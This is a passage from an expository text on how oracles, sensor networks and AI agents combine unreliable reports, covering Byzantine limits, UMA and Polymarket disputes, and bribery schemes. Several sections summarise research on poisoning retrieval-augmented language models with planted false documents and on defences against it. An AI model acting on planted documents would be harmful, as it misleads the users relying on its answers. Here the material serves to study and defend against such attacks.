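A median also discards a reading that is correct but unusual. If six thermometers read 4 °C and the seventh reads 11 °C because the door seal beside it leaks, the median is 4 °C while the vials near the leak spoil. The agent should therefore see the separate readings as well as the median.

### Agreement between nodes that don't trust one another

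The proof assumes that somebody has the full list of reports. In the store, one computer reads all seven thermometers. An oracle network avoids using such a computer, since whoever ran it could change the list. The nodes have to agree on the list by sending each other messages, and a faulty node may report one price to some nodes and another price to the rest, or report nothing. Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine when the faulty node may behave in any way.

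Say there are *n* nodes and up to *f* of them are faulty. A node can't insist on more than *n − f* reports, because the faulty nodes may never send theirs. But the missing reports don't have to be the faulty ones. They may come from honest nodes with slow connections, in which case all *f* faulty nodes are among those that did report, alongside only *n − 2f* honest ones. The honest reports outnumber the faulty ones only if

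*n − 2f > f*, which means *n > 3f*.

More than two-thirds of the nodes must therefore be honest. A network of seven can tolerate two faulty nodes but not three. If three are faulty, a node might have to proceed after four reports, three of them false. Some protocols need only an honest majority, but they assume that every message arrives within a known time, which the internet doesn't guarantee.

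Chainlink's *Understanding Blockchain Oracles* states that an attack on a decentralised network "requires compromising a majority of the network simultaneously". This overstates the security of any network that follows the two-thirds rule. A 31-node network of this kind tolerates ten faulty nodes and waits for 21 reports. If eleven nodes stop responding, only 20 reports arrive and the feed halts.

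### Sensors that measure different things

Control engineers arrived at the limit of one half separately. The controller of a power grid or a chemical plant rarely has seven copies of one instrument. It works out what is happening from sensors that measure different things, and Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many of those sensors an attacker can corrupt before the controller gets it wrong. Leaving out the control signals, which the controller knows anyway, their model is:

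*x(t+1) = A x(t)*
*y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)*

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as the temperatures of the air and the walls, and the matrix *A* determines how the state changes from one moment to the next. The readings of the *p* sensors are *y*, and the matrix *C* determines what each sensor would read if nobody interfered. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for an unattacked sensor and can be any number for an attacked one. The controller has to find *x* from *A*, *C* and *y*.

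Fawzi and colleagues prove that the controller can correct any attack on *q* sensors if and only if every pair of different states would produce different readings on more than *2q* sensors over the period observed. Suppose two states, hot and cold, differ on only *2q* sensors. When the store is hot, the attacker takes over *q* of those sensors and makes them read as they would in the cold. Half of the *2q* sensors now indicate hot, the other half indicate cold, and the remaining sensors fit both states, so the controller cannot compute which state is the true one.

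Two states can differ on at most *p* sensors, so *q* must be less than *p/2*. For almost all choices of *A* and *C*, the controller can correct as many attacked sensors as that limit allows, which is *p/2 − 1* rounded up. For seven sensors that is three, the same as for the median.

The theorem applies more widely than the median because the sensors don't all have to measure the same thing. The store could check a thermometer against the compressor's power use and the temperature outside, if its engineers know how the three are related. The theorem also implies that once the controller has taken as many rounds of readings as the state has components, further rounds don't increase the number of attacked sensors it can correct for.

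These results hold for an idealised system in which the equations are linear, the honest sensors have no noise and the attacker never switches to other sensors. Finding the right state can also take an impractical amount of computation. The paper offers a faster method, but that method may tolerate fewer attacked sensors.

Detecting an attack takes fewer honest sensors than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the example of a system with seven sensors in which an attacker must control at least five to go unnoticed, but only three to prevent a reliable correction. The gap is wider in the store, where all seven thermometers should roughly agree. Four false readings can control the median, but the attacker would need all seven to avoid visible disagreement. If four thermometers read 30 °C and three read about 4 °C, the software can't tell which group is right, but it can call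 the pharmacist instead of acting.

### Failures with a common cause

Whether a majority will fail depends on how far the reporters fail together. Take five sensors that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least three are wrong at once is

*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009*,

or about 0.9%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a fault that makes all five wrong, perhaps because a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference thermometer. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

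*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.058*,

or about 5.8%. Extra sensors do little about this:

| Number of sensors | Wrong majority, independent faults only | Wrong majority, with a 5% common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Going from five sensors to nine lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points. Keeping five sensors and halving the chance of the common fault lowers the risk by 2.5 points, so the owner would do better to buy a second reference thermometer than four more sensors.

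Oracle nodes run by different companies in different countries may still share a source. If ten honest nodes had read the price of DAI from Coinbase during the spike in November 2020, all ten would have reported about $1.30. A backup feed can also go down in the same attack as the main one. Even separate sources have to be combined sensibly, which Nostra's oracle failed to do when it blended two quotes that disagreed wildly.

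An attacker will look for a single point where many reports can be corrupted. If seven thermometers send unsigned readings through one network box, the attacker can change the readings there instead of tampering with four of the thermometers.

### Three models that read the same evidence

Language models can serve as reporters too, but their errors overlap heavily. Tarun Kota of Yale University measured the overlap in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Three models answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on real events, had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that the paper's text calls GPT-5 nano and its results tables call GPT-4o. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine.

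| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

(Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%.)

If the models' errors were independent, a majority of three models that are each right 82% of the time would be right about 91% of the time. But the best vote beat DeepSeek alone by only one percentage point, or about 12 questions. Kota calls the gain statistically significant, but the study's significance tests compare the voting methods with each other and with the debate, not with DeepSeek.

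The gain was small because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. A vote can also override a more accurate model. On questions about elections, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the weighted vote.

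In the debate, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning and then answered again. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers in the second round, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. These counts don't support Kota's explanation for the fall to 76%, which is that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers. The debaters were already less accurate before they saw each other's reasoning. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous answers in the independent vote. The two set-ups used different instructions, which may account for much of the gap. The study shows that this debate didn't help, but it doesn't establish that debating caused the lower accuracy.

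Its most useful result is a rule for when to ask a person. Kota sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above 0.91, the median for all questions:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.87% correct (563 questions) | 75.42% correct (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.52% correct (46 questions) | 58.18% correct (165 questions) |

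A system that settled only the confident, unanimous answers would handle 563 questions (47%) automatically, get 12 of them wrong, and send the other 626 to people. Confidence is informative only when the models agree, because a split vote is little better than a coin toss at any level of confidence. Kota tested the rule on the same questions used to set the cut-off, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

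The rule depends on the packet being sound, because all three models read the same one. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television show *Saturday Night Live* in a given season. He did, but none of the ten sources in the packet mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". A fourth model reading the same packet would probably have answered "no" too. The models also could not answer that the evidence was insufficient, an option Kota recommends adding.

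Sometimes the packet did contain the answer and the models misread it in the same way. The models were asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Their sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three answered "no" because no source stated that the bill had become law.

Kota didn't test planted evidence, and acknowledges that a false source would reach every model. It might mislead only two of the three, in which case the split vote would alert a person. But when every search result supported a plausible falsehood, the models that Yang and colleagues tested adopted it 68% of the time on average. Three such models would all adopt it 31% of the time if they erred independently, and more often if their errors were correlated. An operator therefore can't learn much from the 97.87% figure about how the rule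 would perform under attack.

### Answering from each document separately

An agent may gain more from reading documents separately than from adding models to read them. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and gives them all to the model at once. One false but persuasive document can then affect how the model interprets the rest.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating the documents as separate reporters. Its method, RobustRAG, divides the documents into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A false document can spoil only its own group's answer. For some questions, the paper proves a minimum quality for the final answer, even against an attacker who knows the method and can insert a limited number of documents with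 any content.

Combining text is harder than combining temperatures, because sentences have no middle value. RobustRAG combines keywords or the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and loses information either way. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead. The main model answers from each document alone, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for conflict. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, and the main model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher.

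The method has the same limit as the median. The software picks exactly the honest documents if fewer than half of the documents are false, the honest ones never contradict one another but contradict every false one, and the checker makes no mistakes. The honest documents then form a consistent set that contains more than half of the total. Any consistent set with a false document must exclude all the honest ones, so it is smaller.

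In practice, honest documents can contradict each other. For example, a page from a few years ago that names Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor contradicts one from today. When Shen and colleagues allow for a checker that makes some mistakes, their proof covers cases where at most a fifth of a large set of documents is false. Their simulations suggest that the method works with about three false documents out of ten.

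They also tested the method on 100 news questions, with GPT-4o-mini reading ten search results. When they replaced the top result with a false one, accuracy fell from 77% to 45% without a defence. Voting can easily tolerate one false document in ten, and accuracy fell only from 76% to 70% with their method and from 71% to 67% with RobustRAG.

Voting by groups of documents is more fragile than voting by single documents, because one false document contaminates every group it belongs to. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares all possible groups of a fixed size, and its guarantee requires more than half of them to be clean. Ten documents form 45 pairs. Two false documents leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. The guarantee for pairs therefore covers two false documents in ten, whereas a vote by single documents could withstand four. The advantage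 of grouping here is that the model writes only one answer, because the software chooses a representative group by comparing numerical summaries of the texts. With 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy on one set of questions, with the attacker's answer appearing 1% of the time.

In a harsher test, Wei, Hu and colleagues (*ShieldRAG*, 2026) planted up to five false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer, in a collection from which the system retrieved five documents at a time. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 100 general-knowledge questions. Each cell shows the share of answers that were correct, then the share that matched the attacker's answer.

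| False documents planted | No defence | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% correct | 56% correct | 87% correct |
| 1 | 61% / 22% | 50% / 15% | 84% / 3% |
| 3 | 47% / 41% | 39% / 40% | 85% / 5% |
| 5 | 30% / 64% | 29% / 58% | 77% / 5% |

In Wei and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG gave fewer correct answers than no defence, even when nobody had planted false documents. It reduced the attacker's success slightly, and with five false documents the attacker's answer usually won the vote, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and RobustRAG did much better in Shen and colleagues' experiments, so how much accuracy it loses evidently depends on the model and the documents. Wei and colleagues didn't test Shen and colleagues' method.

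ShieldRAG seems to break the limit of one half, but it does so by bringing in other evidence. It uses the first batch of documents only to collect candidate answers. It then searches again for each candidate, leaves out the documents it has already used, and adds information about the question from the model's memory. When Wei and colleagues let the old documents back in, accuracy with five false documents fell from 77% to 64%.

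Much of the rest of ShieldRAG's accuracy under attack probably came from the model's memory. With no documents, Llama answered 81% of these questions correctly, compared with 77% for ShieldRAG under the heaviest attack. On the other two sets of questions, ShieldRAG's score under the same attack was within two percentage points of the model's score without documents. A model can answer general-knowledge questions from memory, but not questions about a recall notice that a manufacturer issued yesterday.

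### Deciding who counts as a reporter

Every limit in this section is a fraction of the total number of reporters, so it matters who controls that number. The store's owner knows there are seven thermometers, and an attacker can't add an eighth. But on the web, anyone can publish seven pages that seem to come from different sources. Security engineers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many, and it can give a single liar a majority without corrupting any honest source.

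*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) describes two main ways to prevent this. Some systems give weight to votes that people back with money, and others select reporters by their reputation. Shen and colleagues use search rankings in a similar way, reasoning that pushing a false page to the top of the results is harder than publishing one. That helps with popular questions, for which many established sites compete, but less with an obscure batch number that only a handful of pages mention.

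An agent can also try to count original sources instead of pages. If five sites carry the same recall notice, the store's agent should find out whether five organisations tested the batch or four of the sites copied the first. This takes more work than counting pages, and the pages may not contain the answer.

### Chainlink's case for agents

Chainlink's *Why AI Needs Blockchain Oracles for Secure Automation* argues that agents should get their data through oracle networks. The claimed benefits are data validated by several independent node operators, fewer hallucinations, and the option of polling several language models for "a more trusted response". Chainlink sells these services, and according to a disclaimer on the page, a language model wrote or substantially helped write the text, which may contain errors. The argument could still be right, but the page includes no measurements to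 support it.

The case is reasonable for questions that can be specified in advance and that several separate sources can answer, such as the store's electricity price. If a hacker changed the price on one website, or took over one node, the median would hardly move. The network's signatures would also give the supplier and the store a figure that neither could have altered, which is useful if a contract between them depends on it. If only the store needs the figure, its own software can read several websites and take the median without a blockchain. Chainlink acknowledges that decentralised networks are slower and more expensive than a single source.

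A network would not have protected the store from the supplier who pushed the market price to $0.90 for ten minutes, because every honest node would have reported $0.90. A network also can't easily answer a question nobody foresaw, such as whether a particular insulin survives forty minutes at 11 °C. The agent could ask several models, as Chainlink suggests, but in Kota's study this added about one percentage point of accuracy when all the models read the same evidence.

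Before paying for such a feed, an operator should ask where each node gets its data and how many original sources there are. The number of nodes shows how many node operators would have to fail or collude, but not how many exchanges, laboratories or thermometers an attacker would have to manipulate.

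## Paying for true reports and allowing disputes

Taking the median protects a contract only while most reporters are honest, and it gives them no reason to be. Some oracles therefore pay reporters for good reports and fine them for bad ones. The payment has to depend on something a contract can measure, usually agreement with the other reporters, because an oracle that could check the truth directly wouldn't need reporters.

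### Paying people to match the majority

Vitalik Buterin's *SchellingCoin* (2014) describes such a scheme for the price of ether. Each participant first submits a single hash of their price and address, so that nobody can copy anyone else's answer. Once the hashes are in, everyone reveals their price. The contract sorts the prices and pays everyone whose price falls in the middle half.

The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms each get the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Seven of the numbers look random and the eighth is 100,000. Most people would pick 100,000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. A choice that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point. Buterin argues that the truth is the strongest Schelling point. Reporters can each look up the price of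 ether without ever speaking to each other, but they would have to agree on a false price before they could all report it.

The scheme still rewards agreement, so it rewards truth only as long as voters expect others to report it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised betting markets, compares it to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by predicting the other judges' choice. A voter who knows the right answer but expects the majority to get it wrong earns more by voting with the majority.

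Truthcoin, Paul Sztorc's 2014 proposal, is designed to make conspiracies among voters unstable. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* quotes the proposal's reasoning that the reward is highest when only 51% of voters agree. An honest voter gains when others lie and lose, so voters have a reason to join a cartel, encourage its members to lie and then vote honestly themselves. The organisers can therefore never be sure how many votes they control.

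The betting platform Augur, first described in *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015), has a more drastic last resort. People who disagree about a result stake the platform's token, REP, on competing answers. If the dispute grows large enough, the platform splits into several versions, called universes, each with its own answer. REP holders must choose one, and the tokens should keep their value only in the universe people want to use. In 2026 a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission triggered such a split. Holders had two months to move their tokens, according to *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article in The Defiant that reads much like a press release.

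### The bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains a flaw that Andrew Miller found in the scheme in January 2015. Suppose voters must say whether a shipment of insulin stayed cold, and it did. Each voter earns $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants the answer to be "spoiled" promises $11 to anyone who votes "spoiled" and ends up in the minority. If "spoiled" wins, the briber pays nothing.

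| | You vote "cold" (true) | You vote "spoiled" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "cold" | $10 | $11, from the briber |
| Most others vote "spoiled" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "spoiled" pays better in both rows, so a voter who cares only about money will do it even if they are certain the attack will fail. If all voters reason this way, "spoiled" wins and the briber owes nothing.

Voters have to believe the briber's promise to pay, and a smart contract can make it credible by holding the money and paying it out automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study what happens to a blockchain's own consensus when such bribery contracts are cheap and require no trust. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analyse bribes paid for following instructions and bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Miller's bribe is paid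 only if the attack fails, so the briber pays nothing if it succeeds.

Deposits make the attack harder. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote "spoiled" and still lose, so the briber needs $5,500 to back a promise of $11 per voter. If voters in the minority also lose a $1,000 deposit each, the briber must promise $1,011 per voter and needs $505,500. A successful bribe still costs the briber nothing, but far fewer people could make a believable offer.

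The argument assumes that voters hear about the bribe, trust that it will be paid and care only about money. Real voters may have scruples, or own tokens that would lose value. Buterin already noted in 2014 that, in theory, someone with 1% of the votes could take over SchellingCoin with a tiny bribe, but he called the idea absurd in practice. He also pointed out that Bitcoin has the same theoretical weakness and has survived. So the attack shows that these payments aren't enough to produce honest answers, but not that any particular vote will go wrong.

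### How UMA's optimistic oracle works

A vote on every question would be slow and expensive. UMA, which settles most bets on Polymarket, runs an optimistic oracle, meaning that it accepts a claim unless somebody objects. UMA describes these steps:

1. A contract posts a question with its rules, a reward, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge window.
2. A proposer submits an answer and puts up the bond.
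3. Anyone who disagrees can put up a bond of their own before the window closes. UMA says that windows currently range from two hours to two days. If nobody objects, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus the reward.
4. If somebody objects, people who have staked UMA tokens, meaning locked them up as a deposit, vote on the answer. They submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
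5. An answer wins with 65% of the staked tokens. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the majority.

The vote also decides who loses a bond. In UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, both sides put up $10,000. The winner gets $15,000 and UMA keeps $5,000. If the winner got the full $20,000, a dishonest proposer about to be caught could dispute their own claim from a second account and lose nothing.

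On Polymarket, a first objection usually cancels the proposal and reopens the question, and a second one leads to the vote. According to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, a proposer puts up $750 to earn $2. If others catch every mistake, proposing is profitable only for someone who is wrong less than once in 376 times. An objector risks $750 to win at most $375, so objecting is profitable only if the chance of winning the vote is at least two in three. The objector's profit depends on how the token holders vote, which may not match what happened.

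Few proposals are disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's records, a rate of about 1%. Rare disputes keep the system cheap but weaken the incentive to check. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a checker who finds every error earns at most $3.75 per proposal on average. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a careful 20-minute check by a person at about $4 and a light check with AI at about $0.20. At an error rate of 0.1%, the AI check could still be profitable, but the human check would not be. Many checkers also have money on the outcome, which gives them another reason to check.

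### When a fixed bond is too small

UMA's designers accept that ["any on-chain oracle can be corrupted — for a price"]. Their security condition is therefore that corrupting the answer must cost more than it earns.

Suppose a pharmacy has insured a shipment for $5,000 and a wholesaler has insured a warehouse for $1 million. Both contracts use the same oracle with a $750 bond. A dishonest policyholder claims the stock spoiled, and there is a 1% chance that nobody objects in time. If somebody objects, the claim fails and the policyholder loses the bond.

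| | Shipment | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Payout if the false claim succeeds | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average gain (1% of the payout) | $50 | $10,000 |
| Average loss (99% of the bond) | $742.50 | $742.50 |
| Average result of trying | −$692.50 | +$9,257.50 |

The bond deters fraud up to a payout of $74,250. To protect the warehouse contract, the bond would have to exceed about $10,100, or checkers would have to miss fewer than one false claim in 1,300. Larger contracts probably attract more checkers. A larger bond ties up more of honest proposers' money, and UMA warns that a very high bond may keep people from challenging bad proposals.

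If somebody objects, the attacker can still try to win the vote. UMA relies on the value of its token to deter this. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw, and UMA expects the token's price to fall sharply before then if a majority has voted for a false answer. Suppose $20 million of tokens are staked, so an attacker needs $13 million of them to control 65%. If the price then halves, the attacker loses $6.5 million. That is enough to deter an attacker who could make $5 million from the false answer, but not one who could make $10 million, whether from a single contract or from two in the same round of voting.

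Liu and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The stake behind a question should be at least the possible gain divided by the share of votes needed to control the result, and stake that secures one question can't count in full towards another. For a gain of $5 million and a 65% threshold, the required stake is about $7.7 million. When they applied the rule to 3,029 challenged Polymarket questions, 24 needed more stake than UMA's voters had. The test overstates the danger by treating all the money riding on a question as the attacker's possible gain. But UMA doesn't take the stake of a dishonest majority that wins, so the test also understates the danger.

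*SoK* points out that a fall in the token's price is also a poor long-term deterrent, because it makes the next attack cheaper. The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to decide any question. A briber could approach those holders instead of buying tokens, and UMA lists bribery among its known issues.

Augur's developers say a redesign would raise the cost of an attack from about 92% to 134% of the total value of Augur's tokens, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. That would help, but the cost would still depend on the token's value, while the attacker's gain depends on how much people have bet.

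### Disputed results on Polymarket

In March 2025 a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "Yes", another person objected, and a vote of token holders upheld "Yes". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a report that one holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes.

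Polymarket acknowledged that the question had "resolved against the expectations of our users" and against its own clarification of the rules. It still refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

One holder with 25% couldn't have decided the vote alone. If the threshold was 65%, as it is now, other voters supplied at least 40 percentage points. They may have had bets of their own, or sincerely thought the news justified "Yes". They may also have expected the large holder's side to win and joined it to avoid a fine, as in the beauty contest. Secret voting makes joining the expected winner harder, but people can still announce their votes elsewhere.

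Liu and colleagues treat the case as a security failure because publicly available evidence contradicted the result. A month later, UMA published a general defence of its oracle in *The Economics of Truth* (2025), which argues that the oracle makes lying expensive and reports that 98.6% of its results went undisputed. That figure shows that the system handles routine questions smoothly, but it is little evidence of how the system handles questions on which somebody could make millions from a wrong answer, because there are few such questions.

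A better defence is that most disputes do not involve fraud. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

In other disputes, people agreed on the events but not on the meaning of a word. People traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Traders proposed and disputed both answers before the vote settled on "No", according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). Critics blamed concentrated voting power and subjective judgment, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

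Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reports that a question about a peace deal with Iran, with $345 million at issue, got stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". In another dispute, Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold some before a question's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and traders sued Polymarket over the answer "No". Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, describes a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation. The process remains in use, and in early December 2026 a question about the wallets of Bitcoin's inventor went to "final review" after objections to two proposals of "Yes".

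Bigger bonds wouldn't settle what "suit" means. Vague wording also makes corruption cheaper, because a large holder can vote for the answer that pays and call it an interpretation. If the public accepts that excuse, the token's price won't fall, and the holder avoids the main penalty.

By October 2025, disputed Polymarket questions had a combined trading volume of $972 million. Volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, so the amount of money that depended on the disputed answers was much smaller.

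### What Polymarket changed

UMA has since introduced a version of its oracle that lets the operator restrict who may propose answers. The security firm OpenZeppelin published an audit of the new contract in August 2025. Restricting proposals to experienced people should reduce the premature ones, which cause most disputes. It doesn't address the concentration of votes, which was the critics' main complaint after the minerals deal. Users also have to trust whoever draws up the list of approved proposers.

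Question creators also clarify their rules after publishing them. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications on the blockchain, most of them made after the question had gone to the oracle but before anybody had proposed an answer. The timing may be innocent, because that period typically lasted two to nine days on Polymarket's newer contracts, and the event may not have happened yet. But people who had already bet could find that the question had changed.

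Better-written rules may prevent fewer disputes than one would hope. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had been disputed, and asked which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes mostly arise from conflicting reports and unforeseen events, although the models may have missed ambiguities in the rules.

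Liu and colleagues would add a second stage where a trusted reviewer can take the stake of people who voted for a false answer. They prove that no group of voters could then profit from corrupting a question that meets their stake rule. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every corrupted result, that the reviewer always judges correctly and that each question has one right answer. It would therefore apply to the minerals deal but not to the suit. It also relies on a trusted reviewer, whom a token vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

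### Is the oracle trilemma a theorem?

People sometimes attribute these difficulties to an "oracle trilemma", the claim that no oracle can achieve scale, decentralisation and truthfulness at once. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* calls this an "impossibility result", but supports it with a citation rather than definitions or a proof.

A theorem would have to include a measure of each property and show how much of one an oracle must give up to gain another. The two-thirds limit in the previous section does this, because it follows from stated assumptions about faulty nodes and message delays. Pasdar and colleagues come closer to definitions when they discuss truthfulness, which they link to identifying data providers and making them put up a stake. But they present truthfulness as a design requirement and don't claim that it conflicts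 with scale or decentralisation.

The trilemma is best treated as a rule of thumb. It describes UMA fairly well, because asking many token holders about every question would be slow, while a small panel would be quicker but easier to corrupt. It fits less well for a price feed of a heavily traded currency, because many independent operators can report that price cheaply and accurately enough for most purposes.

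### Making data suppliers pay for errors

The companies that supply data to the medicine store's agent could also put up bonds. Suppose a firm that sells recall notices deposits $60,000 with a third party to compensate the store if a false notice leads the agent to destroy good stock. If the store holds $50,000 of insulin, the deposit covers the loss. But if the firm sends the same notice to a hundred such stores, a single error could cost $5 million. The deposit also won't deter a firm that could make $200,000 by having a competitor's product destroyed.

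Legal liability can cover larger sums without locking up money. Budish (2018) contrasts the trust that Bitcoin creates with trust based on law, reputation and collateral. Courts and enforcement cost a society a roughly fixed amount and protect a great deal of business at little extra cost, whereas a bond has to grow with the amount it protects. A drug manufacturer could lose its factories, licence and reputation, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter it more than any deposit it would agree to.

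Liability works only if the store can find the supplier, prove the error and collect the money. Even then, compensation can't help a patient who needed the insulin that night. Signed notices help with proof, but a contract may limit what the supplier owes, and the store can't collect from an anonymous website. The store's owner could therefore let the agent search the open web for warnings but require a notice from a bonded or liable supplier before it destroys stock.

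A language model can't be fined in the ordinary sense because it owns nothing, so a person or company has to pay the injured party. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* mentions a proposal by the oracle developer Supra in which AI agents lock up collateral and lose some of it when they perform badly. Whoever supplies the collateral then has a reason to choose and test the model carefully. Developers can also use the penalties to train the agent, but that doesn't compensate the injured party.

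Paying AI reporters to match the majority would be riskier than paying people to do so. SchellingCoin assumes that it's hard for separate reporters to settle on the same falsehood. Language models do this without communicating, because their errors overlap. A scheme that rewarded agreement would pay them for their shared mistakes, and training on those rewards would teach them to predict each other. Reporters built to maximise income might also accept Miller's bribe more readily than people, who have scruples and don't always work out which choice pays more.

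### Acting unless somebody objects

An agent can work like an optimistic oracle by announcing an action and carrying it out unless somebody objects in time. This suits actions that people can undo. If the agent moves a suspect batch to a locked refrigerator and the pharmacist disagrees two hours later, the pharmacist can move it back. An objection can't restore a batch the agent has destroyed, so the agent should wait for approval before taking an action that can't be undone.

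The pattern also needs somebody who can tell that the agent is wrong. Anyone can check online who won an election, so a false claim about it has thousands of potential challengers. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's question on the US presidential election, with $3.6 billion in trades, went through a two-hour challenge period in November 2024. But only a handful of people can check the temperature inside one refrigerator. If the agent announces at 3 a.m. that a batch has spoiled, a two-hour window may close before any of them wakes up. Even a pharmacist who is awake needs a separate thermometer or a way to inspect the vials to check the claim.

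The challenger also needs a reason to check. UMA pays people who catch errors, but a pharmacist who catches one usually gets nothing extra and may have to justify the delay. The store's owner, like a trader with money on the outcome, has a reason to check because the owner would lose the insulin. An owner who relies on employees to check should give them paid time to do it and not penalize them for mistaken objections.

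When an action can't wait, somebody else can take on the risk of acting early. UMA calls this person a "designated waiter". In Across, a service that moves money between blockchains, a relayer pays the customer almost immediately, waits several hours for the claim's challenge window to close, and then collects the money plus a fee. An insurer could do the same for the medicine store by paying for replacement insulin as soon as the agent reports a failure and settling the claim after someone inspects the old stock. The store would get its insulin in time, the original batch would stay intact until the inspection, and the insurer would bear the cost if the delivery proved unnecessary.

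## When a source becomes worth corrupting

Bonds and lawsuits can penalize a supplier for false data, but many of the sources that oracles and agents rely on never agreed to supply them. A weather service publishes temperatures for pilots, and a newspaper publishes reports for its readers. Outsiders trust these sources because they have usually been right, but they built most of that record when nobody could make money by corrupting them.

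Suppose a public thermometer has given sound readings every day for ten years. That record shows how rarely it breaks, but not how often people would tamper with it if tampering paid. The chance of a false reading has two parts:

*chance of a false reading ≈ chance of an honest fault + chance of a successful attack*

The ten-year record is good evidence only for the first part. The second depends on what an attacker could gain, so it can rise overnight when somebody starts paying out money based on the readings, even though the thermometer hasn't changed. Goodhart's law, a related idea, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it.

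Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show this happening to an instrument, a publisher and a witness. All three involve Polymarket, the betting site where UMA's token holders settle disputes.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from a station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station's readings jumped by 4 and 5 °C, setting the high for each day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

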